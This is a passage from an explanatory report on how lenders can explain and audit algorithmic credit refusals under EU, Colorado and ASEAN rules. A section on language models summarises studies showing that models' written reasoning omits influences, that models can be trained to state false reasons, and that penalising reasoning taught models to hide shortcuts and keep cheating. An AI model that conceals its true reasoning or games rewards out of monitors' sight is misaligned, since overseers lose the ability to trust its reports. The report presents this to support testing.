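Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Someone who is told that her risk score was 0.73 can't verify it, try alternatives or produce evidence against it. Stewart identifies five ways a challenge can fail, including opacity, and finds that most reforms address only opacity.

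*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares what several fields of European law, including data protection and product liability, require of explanations. It concludes that each field requires different properties and that existing methods fall short, especially on correctness and on indicating how confident anyone can be in the explanation. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a newer systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

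The methods can still be useful, but these criticisms mean that a lender can't satisfy the law by buying SHAP software and pasting its charts into letters. The point about confidence is the easiest to act on, since a lender that has run the tests above knows which of its reasons are doubtful.

### Why a language model's reasoning is not a record

Some organisations now screen applications with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Anyone can ask the model why it rejected a candidate and get a fluent answer in seconds, so it seems to solve the whole problem of explanation.

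When a language model is asked to explain a decision, it writes new text, and nothing guarantees that this text matches the calculation behind the decision. The model produces each word from the preceding text through billions of numerical operations. Its training rewards answers that people or automatic graders approve of, so a plausible reason can earn as much reward as a true one. Reasoning that the model writes before it decides is better evidence, because the model uses that text to produce the decision, but it can still leave out something that affected the result.

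In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

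A language model can also decide by one rule and give another as its explanation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. Each model had a hidden rule to follow. Some were trained to give the true rule as their reason, some to give no reason, and some to cite facts that had nothing to do with the decision. The researchers kept only models that followed the hidden rule in more than 95% of test cases, so the models with false reasons were making the intended decisions while confidently explaining them wrongly.

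Zhong and colleagues then tried to predict each model's decisions from ten examples. When the model gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting its internal calculations. When it gave false reasons or none, the tools helped little. The best ones, which measure how sensitive the output is to each fact, improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit. The researchers deliberately trained models to give false reasons, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

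Training can cause the same problem by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the same pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A lender that trained a model until the word "postcode" disappeared from its reasons could easily make the same mistake, because it might have taught the model only to stop mentioning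 postcodes.

The lender should therefore test a language model's stated reason, just as it would test a SHAP figure. It can change the fact given as the reason and run the application again. It will need many runs because the output may vary. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Suppose a model rejects a candidate in 70 of 100 runs and gives a gap in her employment as the reason. If the lender's recruiters remove the gap and the model still rejects her in 69 of 100 runs, the gap was not the reason. If they change the name of her university instead and the rejections fall to 40, they have found a factor missing from the model's explanation, and they can't truthfully send her the letter about the gap.

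## Dividing the duties between developer and deployer and keeping the record

A lender that built its own ensemble can run all of these tests itself. Many lenders rent their models, though, and may not have the information they need to write the explanations they owe applicants.

Suppose a lender keeps its own scorecard but starts renting a newly designed ensemble from a scoring company in January 2028. In March it refuses the woman whose file shows a missed payment that never happened. The lender has her application, her score and a copy of its letter to her. The scoring company has the ensemble's trees, the credit records and the software that calculates SHAP figures. She will write to the lender, because she has probably never heard of the scoring company.

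### ASEAN leaves it to the contract

The ASEAN Guide counts anyone who uses an AI system as a deployer, whether its own staff or an outside company built it, so a lender that rents a scoring system still has a deployer's duties. The Guide advises deployers that buy a system to work with its developer to achieve transparency, using contract terms and joint audits. Because the Guide is voluntary, the scoring company's duties to the lender depend mostly on their contract.

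The lender should ask the developer to give the main reasons for any refusal within, say, five working days, and to warn it before changing the model. The lender also needs permission to test those reasons by resubmitting altered applications, because a licence that bans reverse engineering might forbid such tests. The contract should specify who stores the inputs, model version and score for each decision, or each company may assume the other is doing it.

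In a joint audit, the two companies could compare the stated reasons for 60 past refusals with how the model behaves. This would show whether the reasons are usually right, but it would help this applicant only if her refusal were one of the 60.

With good contract terms, she could get an answer within a fortnight. The scoring company would name the missed payment as the main reason, the lender would ask for her bank statement, and they would find the error. Without such terms, the scoring company can decline to answer, the lender can send an outcome-based letter, and both can still say they followed the Guide. A large bank can probably negotiate the terms it needs, but a small credit union may have to accept the standard contract.

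A model card, which ASEAN also recommends, is an easy way to hand over information that is the same for every applicant, but it can't explain why the lender refused a particular applicant. Besides the model's intended use and AUC, the card should cover how the software calculates reasons, which applicants it uses for comparison, and how often the stated main reason failed a test. The lender should check the AUC on its own applicants, since the sepsis tool that American hospitals bought did much worse in independent testing than its developer had reported.

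### Instructions, logs and changed roles under the EU AI Act

From December 2027, the EU AI Act makes part of this handover compulsory for credit models. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, how people should oversee it, and how to collect and read its logs. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. The lender has to follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

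The words "where applicable" are a weak point, because if the ensemble has no feature for giving reasons, the developer may have nothing to describe, although it must still make the output interpretable. The lender could therefore receive a long manual and still not know why the ensemble rated this applicant as risky. The lender's duties under data protection and credit law don't depend on what its supplier provides. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the applicant may also be able to put her request directly to the scoring company if the lender relies strongly on its score.

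A deployer also becomes the developer in law if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the lender rents a tool for choosing who receives its credit card leaflet and then uses the scores to refuse loans, it has created a high-risk system and takes on the developer's duties, including technical documentation. The original developer must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its tool into a high-risk system. Retraining the rented ensemble on the lender's own loans could also make the lender the developer if the original developer hadn't planned for it.

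### Colorado's duty to hand over information

From January 2027, Colorado will require developers to give deployers documentation that deployers can reasonably understand. The Colorado General Assembly requires it to cover the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. The developer must also provide what the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to applicants, and tell the deployer if it withholds anything. This last requirement is useful because a lender that knows something is missing can press for it or find another supplier. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, the law also applies to nonprofits, so the small credit union will get some of the information it couldn't negotiate for itself.

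If the applicant asks for details of the system and its data, the lender has 15 days to respond under the rules adopted in November, according to Staney. But the lender must provide these details only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". If the scoring company keeps its data sources secret, the lender can respond without them and not break the law, so it has little reason to press the company for them.

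She can also ask for a human review. Staney reports that the lender must confirm this request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The reviewer needs to understand the principal factors behind the score, but the statute may not require the developer to provide them. The developer's duty to provide necessary information refers to the section on disclosures, not the next section, which covers human review. The developer clearly owes instructions for reviews, but these might not reveal the factors behind an individual score.

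The Colorado Department of Law tried to narrow these gaps in its August draft, which would have required developers' instructions to cover, "as appropriate", how to find the primary factors behind a particular output. A developer could have withheld only trade secrets and legally protected information. It would have had to cite its legal authority for withholding them and still satisfy the duty without revealing the secret. For example, the scoring company might have named the missed payment without giving its weight. Later versions replaced this draft, but Regulation B still requires an American lender to give its principal reasons, no matter what its supplier withholds.

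### Where her request can stall

| Obstacle | ASEAN Guide | EU AI Act | Colorado statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The contract decides | The developer can protect secrets but must make the output interpretable | The developer can withhold information but must tell the deployer |
| Changed model version | The contract decides | Instructions must cover changes the developer planned in advance | The developer gives notice of important updates and keeps version records for three years |
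| Missing logs | Recommends an audit trail and a recorder for all inputs | Automatic logs, generally kept for at least six months | The deployer keeps records for three years, but their contents are partly open |
| General-purpose model | The 2024 Guide covers only traditional AI | The lender usually becomes the developer of the credit system | The model's developer may owe no documentation |

Updating a scoring system can lead a lender to give a false explanation without anyone noticing. Suppose the applicant asks in October 2028 why she was refused seven months earlier, and the scoring company replaced version 3.1 with version 3.2 in June. If the lender runs her application through the new version, it may find that her short time in the job is now the main factor. It would then be giving her a reason from version 3.2 for a decision made using version 3.1. The log might not help either,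 because a lender that kept it for only six months would have deleted it in September.

Colorado's version records would show that the model had changed, but the statute doesn't clearly require anyone to keep the old version working. The safest solution is to calculate the reasons at the time of each refusal and store them with the inputs, the version number and the comparison group. At 10 kilobytes each, the records for 3,000 refusals would total about 30 megabytes.

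General-purpose models are harder still. A lender might buy access to a large language model through an interface and ask it to assess applications, but the lender can't inspect the model, and the supplier may update or retire it. Testing the model's stated reasons would also be laborious. For an application with ten facts, the lender could run the original 100 times and then 100 times with each fact changed. That makes 1,100 runs per applicant, or 3.3 million for 3,000 refusals.

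The EU requires makers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them, but this documentation covers the model's capabilities and limits and doesn't explain individual loan refusals. In Colorado, the developer's documentation duty applies only if it offered the model for use in such decisions, so a chatbot company whose terms prohibit that use may not have to give the lender any documentation. The August draft required companies that build a language model into a product and sell it to collect the original developer's documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it down the chain. A lender that can't get stored versions, test access and reasons from anyone in that chain should not use the product to refuse loans.

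### A record that justifies the choice

Before using the ensemble, the lender should write down why it chose it. Developers may be legally required to do part of this, since the AI Act's technical documentation must cover trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. A deployer should instead justify choosing this model over the others it could have used for its own applicants. An EU lender's record could fit on one page.

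| Entry | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding on consumer loans; not mortgages, pricing or debt collection |
| Applicable duties | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22; Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18; AI Act duties on deployers |
| Models compared | Scorecard and additive model, AUC 0.72 each; sparse tree, 0.70; rented ensemble, version 3.1, 0.74 |
| Measured gap | 0.02 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.028) on 10,000 later applicants; 28 fewer bad loans and 28 fewer refusals of good payers |
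| Reason for the choice | The gain is worth having only if we send no reason that has failed its test |
| Explanation method and test results | SHAP, compared with the average applicant; the main reason failed in 150 of 3,000 refusals |
| Human review | A loan officer decides those 150 cases, and every contested refusal, from the documents |
| Owner | The head of consumer credit, by name, who can switch the ensemble off |
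| Review date | 1 March 2029, or earlier if the version changes or the default rate leaves the range of 5.1% to 6.1% |

The reason for the choice is the hardest entry to write. The lender has to say what the gain in accuracy is worth, what applicants lose by it, and what would change its decision. Writing "The ensemble is more accurate" only repeats the measured gap. Here the lender has made the choice conditional on extra work. If a loan officer spends 20 minutes on each of the 150 files, the work takes 50 hours for every 10,000 applicants, which the lender can compare with the money it saves on 28 bad loans.

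The purpose also needs precise wording, because people tend to find new uses for a score. A colleague might use the ensemble to decide which overdue accounts go to a debt collector. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in financial services. The lender would need a new comparison and a new record for this use, since a model that ranks applicants well may be poor at predicting who will pay an overdue bill.

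### What an auditor should look for

An auditor should first compare the record's date with the launch date. If the lender wrote the record six months after launch, it was more likely defending its choice than explaining it. She should also check whether the interpretable models were tested fairly, and whether the lender ran its own tests of the ensemble or copied the developer's figures.

Then she should test some letters. For each refusal in a random sample, she asks the lender to reproduce the score with the version it used, change the main factor and see whether the score moves as the letter implies. If a share e of all letters is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no wrong letter is

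(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate e is 5%, the chance that all 60 letters are correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Sixty correct letters are therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than one in 20 is wrong. Showing that fewer than one in 100 is wrong would take about 300 correct letters. A letter that the lender can't reproduce should count as a failure, because nobody can show that it is true.

The auditor should also check for gaps in the file. If the developer has said that it withheld information, the file should contain the lender's response. If the developer has announced an update, the lender should have repeated its tests. The auditor should also review the loan officers' decisions. Staney lists the evidence of independent human judgment that the Colorado rules accept, which includes the decision-maker's expertise and cases in which the organisation departed from the system's output. If an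 officer has reviewed 400 refusals and upheld them all, the auditor should ask how long the officer spent on each.

### Who answers for a wrong explanation

Suppose a fault in the scoring company's software swaps two labels, so that 200 letters list debt as the reason for refusal when the real reason was a missed payment. The lender is responsible to the applicants because it refused them and signed the letters. It may be able to recover its losses from the scoring company, depending on their contract.

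The Colorado General Assembly set firmer rules for discrimination cases. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. If a court awards $100,000 and attributes 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the lender, a contract clause that made the lender pay the developer's $60,000 would generally be void. The statute does not restrict the two companies' contract in cases where a letter is wrong but no discrimination occurred.

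A lender might worry that its own test results will be used against it. Colorado's attorney general need not offer the usual 60 days to correct a violation if a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If the final rules require accurate reasons, a lender that knows 150 letters are wrong and sends them anyway will have test results showing that it broke the law knowingly. Crenshaw wants "knowing" and "repeated" to cover only systemic or uncorrected violations, not isolated errors. That seems fair to a lender that finds a bad letter and corrects it, but it wouldn't protect one that ignored its own tests. A lender that avoids testing is also at risk, since the same fault in 200 letters could count as a repeated violation.

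Human review is the usual remedy for wrong explanations, but how much it helps depends on the mistake. A loan officer who doesn't know how the ensemble works can still check the missed payment against the applicant's bank statement and correct the record. If the data are right, she can only reassess the application herself. She can't tell whether the ensemble misjudged the applicant or whether the stated reason was the real one, so she may defer to the score.

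Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is meant to prevent this. The reviewer must understand the principal factors, consider the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not default to the system's output. Staney adds that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review, so the reviewer cannot ask a chatbot to explain the score.

The lender can check whether these reviews help by tracking how many of the borrowers approved on review default. About 20% of the people the ensemble refuses would default, so an officer who overturned refusals at random would see roughly that rate. A rate near 20% after two years would suggest that she was guessing, although people who ask for a review may be better risks than the rest. If a default costs the lender ten times as much as losing a good customer, her approvals save money only if fewer than about 9% of those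 borrowers default.

When a review finds a wrong reason, the lender should look for everyone else affected. If swapped labels caused the error, the lender could use the stored versions and reasons to find the other 199 people, send them corrected letters and reopen their applications. Without those records, it could correct only the letter sent to the woman who complained.
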